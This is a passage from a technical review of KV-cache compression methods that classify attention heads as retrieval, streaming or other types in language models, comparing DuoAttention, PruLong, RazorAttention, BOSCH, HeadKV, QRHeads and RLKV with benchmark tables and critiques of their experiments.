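Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Attention*, retested both methods in three models, again with 70% of heads restricted. They trained both on the same mixture of tasks, including question answering, summarization and code, so neither method used its original data. On RULER, the set of synthetic long-context tasks, the average scores were:

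| | Full attention | DuoAttention | PruLong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.00 | 58.30 | 58.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.74 | 65.94 | 69.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.47 | 62.92 | 48.82 |

PruLong did far worse than DuoAttention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which it had previously done better. It scored only 0.2 to 0.7 points higher than DuoAttention in all three models on a version of LongBench. PruLong's advantage therefore doesn't hold in general, and the change of training data may well explain why it did worse in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

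### Sensitivity to the chunk size

Smaller chunks reduce the footprint because the model deletes old entries sooner, but they also limit how far back a streaming head can attend while the model reads the input. In the main text, Bhaskar and colleagues report that reducing the chunks from about 32,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered the performance of DuoAttention and PruLong by up to 20%, a larger drop than for patched chunked eviction. In the appendices, they report the opposite, that PyramidKV and SnapKV lose more performance than the two head-based methods. The main text refers only to the patched versions, while the appendices also cover the naive ones, which may explain part of the conflict.

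Another of their experiments shows more clearly how a model can become dependent on the window size. They applied PruLong to ProLong-8B, a long-context model based on Llama-3-8B, before instruction tuning, and trained the model's weights along with the masks. Recall was best with chunks of 128 tokens, the block size used in training, and got worse with larger chunks, even though the streaming heads could then see more of the text. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the weights had adapted to a fixed window. If so, a head's streaming label holds only for a particular window size.

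### Problems with a fixed division of heads

Patched PyramidKV had the smallest critical footprint on many-shot learning, retrieval-augmented generation, long-document question answering and summarization. It limits how many tokens every head keeps but chooses which ones, while DuoAttention and PruLong decide in advance which heads get the full context and treat all distant tokens in a head alike. Many passages in a retrieval-augmented prompt don't matter for the answer, so keeping all of them in the retrieval heads wastes memory. Deleting tokens is riskier on recall tasks, where the needle may be a single random number that can't be recovered once it is deleted.

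PyramidKV's lead over PruLong also depends on having the question before it deletes context. The naive version lost to PruLong on every task except summarization. The patched version uses the end of the prompt to choose what to keep from each chunk, so it could fail on a follow-up question about something already deleted, as SnapKV did in the test with Mary's and Bob's favourite numbers. PruLong's retrieval heads avoid this problem because they keep everything. PruLong also used less memory on the recall tasks, peaking at 26.3 GiB compared with 33.7 GiB for the best version of PyramidKV.

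Dividing heads into only two types hurts accuracy most at small cache budgets. *CateKV* (2026) reports that DuoAttention's accuracy drops notably once fewer than 30% of heads keep a full cache. CateKV adds a third type, the consistent head, which attends to similar tokens whatever the query. Such a head may need certain distant tokens but not all of them, so neither a full cache nor a streaming window suits it well. By treating these heads separately, CateKV stays close to full attention's accuracy even when only 10% of heads keep a full cache.

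Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *LKV*, replaced the two types with a continuous scale. Their method learns what share of the tokens each KV head should keep, then predicts from each token's key and value whether to keep it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongBench with 15% of the cache and hid the question while the methods compressed the document:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 47.48 |
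| LKV | 46.73 |
| SnapKV | 38.05 |
| PyramidKV | 32.12 |
| DuoAttention | 31.03 |

This is a hard test for DuoAttention, since 15% is far below the budgets that Xiao and colleagues recommend. The result is evidence against giving each head either the full context or a short window, but not against fixed budgets in general, because LKV also fixes its head budgets before the model sees any input. When Zhou and colleagues combined their learned budgets with SnapKV's token selection, the score rose from 38.05 to 44.06, so much of the improvement comes from dividing the memory more finely among heads.

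Elastic Attention adds a small network, the router, that assigns each KV head to full or sparse attention for each input. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with DuoAttention, which fixes the assignment before use. On RULER, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.85 using Elastic Attention with streaming heads, 9.9 points higher than with DuoAttention. Elastic Attention restricted 65% of heads on average, compared with 70% for DuoAttention, which may account for some of the difference.

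Across all six types of task in Qwen3-4B, the router always gave some heads full attention, mostly in the middle and later layers, and always restricted others. The rest switched between full and restricted attention depending on the task. This suggests that a fixed list can identify a stable set of retrieval heads but will misclassify other heads on some inputs. However, the amount of switching partly reflects the training targets that Tang, Qiu and colleagues set, which were 70% sparse heads for question answering and 100% for tasks such as summarization and code.

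## Why the methods pick different heads

Wu and colleagues found that about 5% of heads retrieve, RazorAttention keeps a full cache for 15%, and DuoAttention keeps one for 25% or 50%. A more recent serving system adds another range. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RedKnot*, report that 3.2% to 16.6% of KV heads are "global", depending on the model. These percentages come from different tests, count different units and leave the remaining heads with different amounts of text:

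| | Share | Unit | How a head qualifies | What the other heads keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3–6% | Query heads | It copies more than a tenth of the needle on average | Everything (the test has no window) |
| Bayram | 4.1–8.5% | Query heads | Its highest weight falls in the needle in more than a tenth of tests | Everything (the test has no window) |
| RazorAttention | 15% | Query heads, then every KV head that serves one | It ranks in the top 14% for attention to induction tokens or the top 1% for echo tokens | 4 initial tokens, one average token, and the last 4,000 tokens or last fifth of the input |
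| DuoAttention | 25% in Llama-2-7B, 50% in Llama-3-8B | KV heads | It has one of the highest gates after training on passkeys | 64 initial and 256 recent tokens in the long-context tests |
| Liu and colleagues | 3.2–16.6% | KV heads | It shows long-range behaviour in needle tests | Usually 4 initial tokens, and the last 128 to 4,096, depending on the model |

The figures for RazorAttention and DuoAttention are also budgets, whereas Wu and colleagues counted the heads above a threshold.

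RedKnot is for services that insert the same passages into many prompts. Such a service can compute a passage's keys and values once and reuse them, but they would be slightly different if the model had read the passage after other text. Liu and colleagues call a head global if the preceding text changes its keys and values a lot, and local if they stay nearly the same. RedKnot recomputes the global heads and reuses most of the stored keys and values for the local ones.

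RedKnot attributes changes in a head's cached keys and values to how far back the head attends. But the model computes those keys and values from the output of earlier layers, before the head attends to anything. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so a head there could attend across a whole document and its cache would still never change with the preceding text. RedKnot's profiling step therefore measures the range of a head's attention, which is a different property from the sensitivity of its cache.

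The settings that Liu and colleagues actually run have even smaller reported shares of global heads, from 4.3% to 10.0%, but these figures exclude layers where every head keeps full attention. In Qwen3-32B, the reported share is 9.4%, but the first 48 of the 64 layers keep full attention, so at least three quarters of the KV heads can attend to the whole text. In Qwen3.5-397B, the reported share is about 4.3%. That model has only 15 layers with ordinary attention. RedKnot leaves nine of them unchanged and keeps 40% of the KV heads global in the other six, so 76% of the KV heads in those 15 layers have full attention.

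### Copying, attention and the effect of restriction

Even when two methods count the same unit, they may measure different things: what a head copies, where its attention goes, or what changes when it loses access to distant tokens. Wu and colleagues measured copying. RazorAttention and RedKnot classify heads by where they attend, while DuoAttention and PruLong learn from what restriction does to the model's output. The following heads would get different labels in a test that hides a passkey made of random words:

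| Head | Copies the passkey? | Attends to distant tokens? | Does restricting it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the passkey, but so do several other heads | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Attends to a distant comma with a tiny value vector | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Averages over a whole chapter, and later layers need the average | No | Yes, thinly | Yes |
| Retrieves dates and nothing else | No | No | No |

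The last head would look like a streaming head in all three columns, because the test contains no dates.

Ghaddar and colleagues provide a useful comparison between where attention goes and what it does. Two of the six rankings they tested are almost identical. DCAM ranks heads by the share of their attention that stays within the last 1,024 tokens. FISHER computes the same share, but first multiplies each attention weight by how strongly the model's error responds to it, and squares the result. They used each ranking to choose half the KV heads in four Qwen3 models and restricted those heads to a 1,024-token window:

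| Score with half the KV heads restricted | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle tests, DCAM | 12.3 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Needle tests, FISHER | 76.4 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 81.5 |
| LongBench, DCAM | 22.5 | 33.0 | 42.3 | 31.1 |
| LongBench, FISHER | 29.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 31.8 |

FISHER, which takes the effect on the error into account, does better than DCAM on the needle tests. With three quarters of the heads restricted, its advantage is 39 to 41 points in the three smaller models and 6 points in the largest. On LongBench, however, FISHER is hardly better than DCAM outside the smallest model, and it is worse in the 14B model. Ghaddar and colleagues computed both rankings on needle prompts, so FISHER identifies heads that matter for finding needles, which are evidently not always the heads that matter for other long-context tasks.

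### Query heads and KV heads

A small share of query heads can require a much larger share of KV heads to keep a full cache. Suppose that 5% of query heads retrieve, and that each KV head serves four query heads. If the retrieval heads were scattered independently, a KV head would have an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of serving none of them. About 19% of KV heads would serve at least one and need a full cache. With RazorAttention's 15% in place of 5%, the same calculation gives 48%.

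Independence is only an illustrative assumption. Bayram's counts suggest that query heads that share keys behave somewhat alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bayram found 47 retrieval heads, with an average of 1.5 per KV head among the KV heads that serve at least one. They therefore occupy about 31 of the 256 KV heads, or 12%, compared with 17% under independence. In Qwen2.5-7B, where seven query heads share each KV head, the corresponding average is 2.1, so the 59 retrieval heads occupy about 28 of the 112 KV heads, or 25%, compared with 42% under independence.

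Retrieval heads cluster somewhat within KV groups, since the averages are well above what independence predicts. But fewer than 4% of the groups with any retrieval heads consist entirely of them, which shows that sharing keys doesn't make a whole group retrieve together. Bayram concludes from this figure that retrieval heads don't cluster within groups, but it doesn't rule out partial clustering.

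Counting KV heads instead of query heads explains part of the difference between the methods. It raises the share of retrieval heads from 4.6% to 12% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 7.5% to 25% in Qwen2.5-7B. DuoAttention's 50% for a version of Llama-3-8B is still about four times the 12% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The methods also differ in how they combine the scores of query heads that share a KV head. RazorAttention keeps the full cache for a KV head if any of its query heads qualifies. Ghaddar and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, because this worked better in their preliminary tests than taking the highest. A group with one strong retrieval head and three low-scoring ones would keep its full cache under RazorAttention's rule but might lose it under averaging.

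In some recent models, it is unclear which unit to label. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 64 attention heads in a layer but stores one compressed cache for all of them. Liu and colleagues label one head per layer as global and report an effective share of 4.6%, which they calculate from the tokens the model's own selection mechanism picks. This share isn't directly comparable to 4.6% of the KV heads in a Llama model.

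### Two tests on the same model

Bayram compares two detection methods on the same models and with the same unit, which removes most of these differences. The simpler method produced the counts above, and the stricter one measures attention from each answer token back to the needle.

Bayram compared the resulting lists using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2. For lists of equal length, this means 36% of the heads on one list also appear on the other in Qwen2.5, and 64% in OLMo-2. The overlap is well above chance, since two random lists of 59 heads from Qwen2.5's 784 would share only about 7.5% of their heads.

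The methods may pick different heads because the simpler test examines only the start of the answer, while the stricter one covers all of it. A head that helps copy the fourth character of a passphrase but not the first could fail the simpler test and pass the stricter one. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain the difference. When Bayram ran the simpler test on OLMo-2 at two levels of numerical precision, 86 of the 91 heads found at either level were found at both.

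Bayram then damaged half the heads on each list by zeroing the dimensions that change most slowly with distance. In Qwen2.5-7B, damaging either set almost completely destroyed recall, although the two sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 14%. So either list would have seemed correct if Bayram had tested it alone.

The result was different in Mistral-7B. Damaging heads from the stricter list eliminated recall, while damaging other heads in the same layers did no harm. Damaging heads from the simpler list had a much weaker effect, and damaging unlisted heads in the same layers reduced recall to 0.585, so the simpler list had probably missed heads that recall depends on in Mistral. Bayram ran each of these comparisons only once.

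### Choosing heads as a set

Most methods rank the heads and restrict those at the bottom, although a head's importance can depend on which others are restricted. BOSCH, the method that Ghaddar and colleagues published in April 2026, searches for a good set of heads instead. It can't try every combination, because Qwen3-1.7B alone has 224 KV heads, and there are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose half of them. It therefore works in three stages:

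1. Starting from the top layer, it tries different choices of heads to restrict within one layer, keeps the best, and moves down to the next. The restrictions in the layers above stay in place.
2. It uses the drop in accuracy at each layer to decide how many heads to restrict there, so sensitive layers keep more full heads.
3. It starts again with those quotas and searches several layers together, beginning with the layers that tolerate restriction best.

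At each step, BOSCH measures how often the restricted model predicts the full answer correctly on 64 needle prompts of 32,000 tokens. The search takes up to four hours for the smallest model and 14 for the largest on eight GPUs, while computing a ranking takes less than an hour.

BOSCH's lead over the best of the six rankings grew as more heads lost access to distant tokens. On the needle tests, it led by 0.3 to 4.8 points with half of the heads restricted and by 3.1 to 12.0 points with three quarters restricted. A good ranking therefore finds nearly as good a set when many heads keep the full context, but interactions between heads seem to matter more when fewer do.

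The best set of heads also depends on the kind of needle. With half the heads in Qwen3-1.7B restricted, RazorAttention's ranking scored at least 99 on tests with a single needle in up to 16,000 tokens, while BOSCH scored 85 to 88. On harder tests, where the model must pick one needle out of several similar ones, RazorAttention's ranking scored 26 to 43 and BOSCH scored 67 to 77. Distinguishing a fact from similar ones evidently requires heads beyond those needed to find one conspicuous fact.

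No method preserved performance on LongBench. Even with half the heads at full context, the models lost 11 to 19 points with BOSCH. DuoAttention lost almost nothing at the same budget, but it was tested on a different model and kept the initial tokens in every cache, while BOSCH used a plain window. We therefore can't tell from these results whether keeping half the heads at full context is enough for long documents in general.

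If a fixed ranking were best at every budget, the heads restricted at a small budget cut would stay restricted at a larger one. Ghaddar and colleagues found that many did not:

| Increase in restricted heads | Share of the first set that regained full attention | Share if both sets were random |
|---|---|---|
| From 25% to 50% | 26–30% | 50% |
| From 50% to 75% | 15–16% | 25% |
| From 75% to 87.5% | 5–7% | 12.5% |

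The final column is calculated for comparison. The turnover in the search results is roughly halfway between that of a fixed ranking, which would be zero in every row, and that of choosing a new set at random. Some of this turnover may come from the search itself, since it tries only a tiny fraction of the combinations and may find a different good set each time. Repeating the search at the same budget would show how much comes from this.

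Ghaddar and colleagues tested whether the changes matter by again restricting the heads that had regained full attention and giving full attention to an equal number of randomly chosen restricted heads. In Qwen3-1.7B with half the heads restricted, the needle score fell from 78.3 to 57.1, although only about 17 of the 112 restricted heads had changed. The 8B model's score fell from 90.3 to 79.5.

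This supports their view that a head can be safe to restrict at one budget but not at another. However, the search had already optimized the set, so almost any swap would probably make it worse. A better control would restrict the same number of other full-attention heads, to test whether restricting the heads from the smaller set does less harm.

Ghaddar and colleagues trained the 8B and 14B models on another 2.5 billion tokens with three quarters of the heads restricted. With the BOSCH or FISHER sets, the models recovered nearly all of their original needle scores, but BOSCH kept an advantage on LongBench. Many of the heads that the original model needed for recall were therefore replaceable once its weights could adapt. An experiment that restricts heads without retraining measures which heads the current weights rely on, and a different set might work after retraining.

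### Heads that retrieve only at some steps

All the lists so far treat a head's role as fixed. Lin, Li and colleagues (*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, February 2026) instead applied Wu and colleagues' copying test to each token of the answer separately, and called a head active at a token if it copied there. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier, so the model had to copy a long string exactly.

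In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads were active at each step, but 238 of 1,024 were active at least once during generation. The active set changed quickly, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.28 between consecutive steps. Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with the static top 20, the heads that copied most often overall, and found a similarity of 0.35.

Extending the static list to 50 and then 100 heads lowered the similarity to 0.21 and 0.12. These values imply that the broader list covers most of the active heads, although the paper concludes the opposite. If 13 heads are active and the static list has 100, the similarity can't exceed 13/100, even when every active head is on the list, so 0.12 is almost the maximum.

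We can calculate a minimum for the coverage. The number of heads on at least one of the two lists is never below 100, so the number on both must average at least 0.1236 × 100, or 12.4. That is 95% of the 12.97 active heads. The same calculation works for their other models, provided that the averages cover the same steps:

| | Active per step | Active at least once | Minimum share of active heads in the static top 20 | In the static top 100 |
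|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 (23%) | 54% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 (22%) | 64% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 (36%) | 45% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 (11%) | 66% | 98% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 (23%) | 60% | 98% |

Retrieval therefore moves from head to head as the model generates text, but mostly within a fixed pool. A static list of 20 heads is too short to cover that pool, while a list of 100, about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, covers nearly all of it.

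Some of the rare activations may also be accidental. The random identifiers contain several hyphens, so when the model writes one, a head that attends to the wrong hyphen could still count as copying. Repeated letters and digits could have the same effect.

### Masking heads that have just copied

Lin and colleagues also argue that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable. At each step, they ran Llama-3.1-8B once to find the active heads, discarded the token, and ran the step again with those heads masked. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads on average, chosen either from the top static heads or at random. Masking the active heads made the model fail at nearly all lengths and needle positions, while masking static or random heads caused only some failures.

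This test is weaker than it seems because an active head is, by definition, one that has just attended to the correct token. Masking all active heads removes every head known to have found the answer at that step, so it is bound to do more damage than masking heads chosen without information from that step.

The static comparison also leaves many active heads unmasked. A similarity of 0.35 means that roughly nine of the static top 20 are active at a typical step, so masking 13 of those 20 would leave perhaps half of the 13 active heads able to supply the token. This would produce the same result even if all the retrieval heads were interchangeable.

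The experiment and the static comparison can also mask different numbers of heads at the same step. The number of active heads varies widely, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If 25 are active at some step, the experiment masks all 25, while the static comparison masks only about 13.

In a second, more direct test of replacement, Lin and colleagues masked up to 20 active heads in 5,000-token prompts and looked for heads that became active only after the masking. When they masked at least five, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the static top 20 became active in this way at the peak step, but accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as the number of masked heads rose to 20. The model therefore has some backup, but not enough to recover an exact identifier after losing most or all of its active heads.

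Many of the masked heads were also in the static top 20, so that result doesn't show that heads specific to one step can do something the static heads cannot. A fairer comparison would mask an equal number of active heads from inside and outside the static list. If masking the heads outside the list did as much damage, the less frequently active heads would clearly matter.

Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages. They counted a head as retrieving if it put enough attention on the supporting facts, not counting the initial and most recent tokens. Masking the active heads again hurt performance the most. This test is less circular because a head doesn't have to match the token being written, but it still selects heads that are already attending to the right evidence at that step.

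### Predicting which heads will be active

If engineers could predict which heads a model is about to use, they could keep distant keys and values in slower memory and load them only for those heads. To test whether the model's final hidden state contains this information, Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the heads active at each step from that step's hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the network found 84% of the active heads, and 83% of the heads it identified were active.

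But the final hidden state is computed after all the attention heads have run. It reflects their outputs and the token the model is about to write, so this result doesn't show that anyone could have identified the heads in advance.

Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the hidden state and the pattern of active heads at the same step and at later steps. They used a method that finds the weighted combination of hidden-state values and the weighted combination of head scores that correlate most strongly with each other. The correlation was 0.966 at the same step, 0.931 one step later and 0.915 two steps later, which they interpret as evidence of an internal planning mechanism.

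A simpler explanation is that the hidden state records only that the model is in the middle of a long identifier. Once the model starts copying one, it will probably still be copying two tokens later, so such a state would correlate strongly with later retrieval without specifying any particular heads. Restricting the analysis to steps within the identifier would separate the two explanations.

A further experiment gives fairer evidence that the choice of heads at each step is useful. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues hid the passages from the model and revealed only the parts that five selected heads attended to most. They compared five heads chosen by the trained network at each retrieval step with five fixed retrieval heads:

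| HotpotQA F1 | Chosen at each step | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.559 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.499 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.358 | 0.343 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.384 | 0.379 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.269 | 0.251 |

Choosing heads at each step helped in four of the five models, but only Llama-3.1-8B gained more than 0.02. With 10 or 20 heads instead of five, that model's gain also fell below 0.02. Although the active heads may change constantly, a short fixed list of heads found the relevant passages almost as well in most of these tests.

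### What a fixed cache has to cover

A fixed cache allocation has to work for every step of the answer. In Lin and colleagues' test, 238 of Llama-3.1-8B's query heads (23%) copied at least once. Covering them all would require 238 full caches, even though only 1.3% of query heads are active at an average step.

The 238 query heads could occupy a much larger share of the KV heads. They would occupy 60 of the 256, also 23%, if they were grouped into as few KV heads as possible, and about 65% if they were scattered independently. DuoAttention's 50% for a version of Llama-3-8B lies between these values.

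This may partly explain why a model with few retrieval heads can need a large cache budget. Small counts cover the heads that copy often, but a safe budget must also include heads that copy occasionally and any that share a KV head with them. Protecting all 238 heads may still be unnecessary, because heads outside the static top 100 account for at most 5% of activations, and about 12 other heads are typically active at the same time. Restricting only the heads outside the top 100 would show whether the model needs them.

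### Head types that change with the input

A fixed list also assumes that heads behave similarly on different inputs. Liu and colleagues say that a head's type, global or local, is largely stable, so RedKnot profiles each model once. But it can switch a local head to full attention during use if a measure of attention at the edge of the head's window suggests that the label is wrong.

Xu, Li and colleagues reject offline labels in *From Rigid to Dynamic* (June 2026). Their method, EntropyInfer, classifies heads by entropy as it processes each input. It divides the text into segments and labels a head rigid if its entropy never exceeds 0.00001, and dynamic otherwise. An entropy that low means all but about a millionth of the weight is on a single item. Rigid heads get a fixed computing budget, while the budget for dynamic heads increases when their entropy changes sharply from one segment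 to the next.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same head could be rigid on one input and dynamic on another. Xu and colleagues show this in a figure but don't report how often heads switch. They estimate entropy from summaries of each segment, built from the highest and lowest values in its queries and keys. Their published algorithm omits the usual division by √d before the softmax. With 128-dimensional vectors, this makes differences between scores about 11 times as large, so a head's attention can appear far more concentrated than it is.

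Rigid and dynamic heads don't correspond to streaming and retrieval heads, because entropy measures how concentrated a head's attention is, not how far away the attended tokens are. When a head changes from rigid to dynamic, its attention has become less concentrated, but its reliance on distant tokens may not have changed.

On LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 48.55 with EntropyInfer and 48.94 with full attention, so adapting to the input can work well. Xu and colleagues compared EntropyInfer with SnapKV, AdaKV and CritiPrefill, which also don't use a fixed list of retrieval heads. We would need a comparison with RazorAttention or DuoAttention at the same budget to know whether adapting to the input works better than fixed labels.

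## Heads needed for question answering and reasoning

Most of the lists of heads compared so far come from tests in which a model repeats a hidden string. Questions about real documents often require more, such as working out which passage matters, combining several facts, or writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. Gema and colleagues found that disabling copying heads harmed performance only moderately when the needle shared no words with the answer, so harder tasks may rely on partly different heads.

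### Needles that require a choice

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Heads Matter*, made the needle test harder. In their example, the text gives John's and Mary's ages and favourite things, and the question asks for the younger one's favourite thing. The model has to work out that John is younger before it can copy the right answer.

They also changed the score, because under Wu and colleagues' strict copying test nearly 70% of heads get zero. Their method, HeadKV, gives each head memory in proportion to its score, so a test that scores most heads at zero can't tell those heads apart. The new score is

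$$S_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{t,i}\,[\text{token } i \text{ is in the correct answer}]$$

Here N is the length of the correct answer. At each step t of writing it, the score adds up the weights a on the correct-answer tokens that are among the N tokens the head attends to most. A head no longer has to attend to the exact token the model is writing, or give it the highest weight. If 40% of its attention falls on the correct answer at every step, it scores 0.4, even if it attends more to the first token.

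HeadKV gives each head a token budget based on its importance, rather than using a fixed division into full and streaming heads. Every head starts with the same budget, and part of each budget goes into a shared pool that HeadKV redistributes in proportion to importance. If the starting budget is 128 tokens and half goes into the pool, a head of average importance ends up with 128 tokens, one with ten times the average gets 704, and one with a score of zero keeps 64. HeadKV then uses SnapKV's method to select the tokens each head keeps.

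The results on six question-answering tasks from LongBench, with an average of 128 tokens per head, separate the effects of the two changes:

| Average score | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 32.90 | 32.98 |
| SnapKV, equal budgets | 26.43 | 26.65 |
| Budgets from the copying score | 30.38 | 31.01 |
| Budgets from the new score, old needles | 31.04 | 31.02 |
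| Budgets from the new score, new needles | 32.00 | 31.41 |

This was a striking result in 2024, since 128 tokens are about 1.5% of the average input and Llama kept 97% of its full score. But the copying score provided 71% of the improvement over SnapKV in Llama and 92% in Mistral. The reasoning needles added 0.96 and 0.39 points, and the new score by itself added 0.66 and 0.01. Fu and colleagues also tried eight sizes for the shared pool and reported the best result, which gives HeadKV some advantage over methods without this setting. Copying heads therefore seem to be a good first guess at the heads needed for question answering, and needles that require reasoning improve on it slightly.

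### Attention from the question to the evidence

In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (June 2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured attention at a different moment. Instead of watching the model write an answer, they looked at where each head attends as the model reads the question, which comes after the document. Their score is

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} a_{ij}$$

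In this formula, q is the set of tokens in the question, D* is the set of tokens in the passages that contain the evidence, and a_ij is the head's attention weight from question token i to passage token j. A score of 0.3 means that, on average, 30% of the head's attention from a question token goes to those passages. The test requires knowing which passages are relevant, but not the answer to the question.

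Zhang and colleagues averaged this score over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, and called the top-ranked heads QRHeads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 32 QRHeads included only eight of the top 32 copying heads, and the top 64 QRHeads included 32 of the top 64 copying heads. Two random lists would share about one head at the smaller size and four at the larger. Measurement noise probably explains only part of the difference between the lists, because when Zhang and colleagues ranked Llama's heads with three separate sets of 128 questions from another dataset, any two of the resulting top 64s shared at least 51 heads.

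Masking the top 32 QRHeads made Llama-3.1-8B fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 copying heads did much less harm. This is surprising because the copying heads were identified using the needle test itself, while the QRHeads were identified using chat histories. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, masking 16 QRHeads also did more damage than masking 16 copying heads, but the gap narrowed with 32. Perhaps some QRHeads help locate the needle, and the copying heads have nothing to copy without them. Zhang and colleagues did not trace the connections between the two groups and acknowledge that they don't fully understand why QRHeads work.

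QRHeads can also be used to search a long document. The model reads the whole document and the question, and the attention of 16 heads determines a score for each passage. The model then answers the question from only the few highest-scoring passages. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this improved on reading the full context by over 10% on LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, where the model checks claims about whole books. Llama-3.2-3B did not improve on CLIPPER, scoring 25.2 with the full book and 24.4 with its five top-ranked chapters.

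These gains come largely from shortening the text, which other search methods can also do. On LongMemEval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.2 with ten passages chosen by QRHeads, 58.4 with ten chosen by Stella, a separate search model, and 58.1 when all the model's heads contributed to the choice. The share of relevant passages found is a better measure of the heads themselves:

| Relevant passages found in LongMemEval (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
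|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 QRHeads, chosen on needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| 16 QRHeads, chosen on LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The new score mattered more here than in HeadKV. It accounts for 1.9 points of the 4.1-point gap between copying heads and the best QRHeads in Llama, and 9.0 points of the 12.5-point gap in Qwen. But the task favours QRHeads, because it ranks passages by attention and the score selects heads for attending to the right passages. The masking results are stronger evidence that the model itself depends on these heads.

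### Heads that long chains of reasoning need

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in response to a prompt of a hundred. Most of its cache then holds its own earlier reasoning, and a head with a short window soon loses access to intermediate results. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* that DuoAttention harmed reasoning models much more than ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Their method, RLKV, first appeared in October 2025.

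RLKV uses the same kind of gates as DuoAttention but trains them with reinforcement learning. The model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem with the current gates and gets a reward for each correct final answer. Training then changes the gates to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. As in DuoAttention, a penalty pushes all gates towards zero.

Training can fail if the penalty lowers the gates so far that the model stops solving problems, because the penalty then continues without any rewards to push the gates back up. Du and colleagues therefore trained only on problems that the intact model could solve, reduced the penalty when rewards fell, and switched it off below a set success rate. After training, they gave full caches to the heads with the highest gates and limited the rest to 16 initial and 64 recent tokens.

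Their results suggest that more heads need a full cache than the small subset they describe. Across three models and eight benchmarks, they could restrict between 20% and 60% of KV heads with little loss, so between 40% and 80% still needed full caches. In 15 of the 24 combinations, the figure was 60%. How many heads can be restricted also depends on the window size. With 60% of heads restricted, Llama-3.1-8B-R1, a version of Llama trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, scored 75.0 on the Math500 problem set with the 80-token window and 80.4 with a window twice as long, compared with 80.8 with full caches.

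The same model allows a comparison with DuoAttention, which Du and colleagues retrained on it and ran with the same short window:

| Llama-3.1-8B-R1 | Full cache | DuoAttention, 40% restricted | RLKV, 40% | DuoAttention, 60% | RLKV, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.2 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| Math500 (harder mathematics) | 83.0 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 78.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
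| MBPP (programming) | 62.6 | 60.6 | 63.8 | 40.4 | 51.8 |
| LongReason (reasoning over 64,000 tokens) | 49.3 | 48.8 | 52.5 | 35.3 | 45.3 |

With 40% of heads restricted, the heads selected by DuoAttention's passkey training worked nearly as well as RLKV's, except on AIME, which has only 30 problems. With 60% restricted, RLKV's heads were clearly better on everything but GSM8K. Although RLKV was trained on mathematics, its heads also worked better for programming and for reading long inputs. The number of heads the model needs varies with the task, as it did for PruLong.

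Du and colleagues call their heads "empirically distinct from retrieval heads", using "retrieval heads" to mean the heads that DuoAttention selects. They base this on the effects of compressing each set, not on how many heads the sets share. When both methods keep 60% of the KV heads, at least a third of the heads on each list must also be on the other, and two unrelated lists would share 60% of their heads. When both keep 40%, the lists could have no heads in common.

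Du and colleagues tested each set by restricting its heads in order, from the highest gate to the lowest. In Llama-3.1-8B-R1 and a similar Qwen2.5 model, restricting RLKV's top heads reduced accuracy much faster than restricting DuoAttention's. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accuracy was about equally sensitive to restricting either set, so the distinction may not hold in every model.

The errors also differed on problems that the intact model could solve. Restricting RLKV's heads mostly led to endless repetition or wrong answers, while restricting DuoAttention's heads mostly led to fluent reasoning that reached the length limit without an answer. Du and colleagues conclude that RLKV's heads keep a chain of reasoning consistent. But reaching the length limit was also a typical error when they used DuoAttention normally, with its retrieval heads intact and the other heads restricted. Because opposite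 changes can produce the same error, the type of error is weak evidence of what either group of heads does.

### Whether post-training brings new heads into use

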